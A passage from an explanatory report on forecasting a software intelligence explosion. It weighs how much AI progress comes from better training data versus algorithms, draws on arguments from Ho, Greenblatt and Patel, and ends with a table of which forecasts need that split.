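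Some corrections make an explosion more likely. Ho thinks the usual estimate of 3× a year is too low, and replacing it with his 10× would raise r by a factor of about 2.1, the ratio of the two logarithms. He expects a several-fold increase, which seems too high. But if half the log gain at 10× a year came from outside data, the rest would be 3.2× a year, so the two corrections would nearly cancel.

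If data accounts for more of the progress and scale for less, an explosion could even be more likely, because gains that depend on scale stop when training compute stops growing. Ho suggests that researchers might avoid that limit by building better reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. He still thinks limited compute would probably prevent an explosion, but he considers the question open.

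### Could automated researchers improve the data themselves?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks automated researchers could do much of the work of improving training data. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he distinguishes spending on human-made examples from research into which data work. He counts the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb as research and calls it an algorithmic improvement. Researchers can test a filter by training a small model on the filtered data and checking its scores, without needing experts to write anything. Automated researchers could run many such tests quickly.

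If Greenblatt is right about this, Patel and Han's result doesn't by itself lower r. Their 12× comes mainly from better filtering of public web text, the kind of data work he expects AI systems to speed up. A forecaster who subtracted all of it would remove progress that automation could reproduce.

Similarly, Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning environments have improved mainly because developers know better what to build and use AI systems to build it, and much less because they hired more experts. He estimates that if each company's spending on human-made examples stayed at about $100 million a year, progress would be less than 25% slower. A 25% slowdown corresponds to the second row of the table, where r stays above 1.

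Patel disagrees about the importance of experts. He thinks turning GPT-3.5 into a good programmer would have been very difficult without the human judgement that developers have built into their training examples and practice tasks. He also cites a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. Greenblatt answers that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replies that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

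The oil comparison shows that a small budget can pay for something essential, which also weakens any argument for or against the importance of data based on the revenues of data-labelling companies. Forecasters need to know the effect of a somewhat larger or smaller supply of expert data. Greenblatt's 25% is an estimate of that effect based on judgement rather than measurement.

Filtering can't produce text better than the best text in the collection. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can readily obtain from people and the things they have made. Improvements so far have moved training data up towards this ceiling. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to construct examples better than any people could give them. Forethought expects this to be possible but harder, and would be surprised if data shortages made a software intelligence explosion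 take more than twice as long.

It also predicts that progress will keep accelerating, because the extra difficulty would be about the same at every stage. In the equation, this lowers k and leaves λ and β unchanged. Every step might take 50% longer but would still take less time than the one before.

That argument assumes r was above 1 to begin with. If forecasters inferred r from years in which developers could draw on a large stock of human knowledge, they may have credited research effort with gains that came from that knowledge, and the correct r could be below 1. Better data might also become harder to construct with each improvement, which would raise β. But Forethought points out that data in many areas are already near the ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible but doesn't establish, the effect is probably small.

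### Which forecasts need the split?

A forecaster who expects spending on compute, research and data to keep growing as before needs only the total rate of software progress. For example, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of artificial general intelligence originally had a median date of around 2050. Ho cites an argument that this was over a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress. Whether the progress she missed came from training data or network design doesn't matter to the forecast, so long as both keep improving.

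| Forecast | Total or split? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When a company will reach a capability if all its inputs keep growing as before | Total | The trend already includes the usual improvements in data. |
| How soon a rival with similar data and access to strong models can match today's best model | Total, including distillation | The rival can use the same shortcuts. |
| How soon a developer without such access can do so | Split | Published methods would not give it the missing data. |
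| What happens if good text runs out or data budgets stop growing | Split | Only part of the trend would slow down. |
| What happens when AI systems do the research on fixed hardware | Split by what those systems can supply themselves | They might speed up filtering but not the supply of human expertise or stronger teachers. |

Greenblatt's forecast belongs in the last row. His median estimate is that fully automated research would bring four or five years of AI progress in one year. Because training compute would hardly grow in that time, he thinks five years of AI progress would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, including improvements in data. If half of the usual log gain depended on outside data and nothing replaced it, the automated researchers would have to fit sixteen years' worth of the remaining progress into that year.
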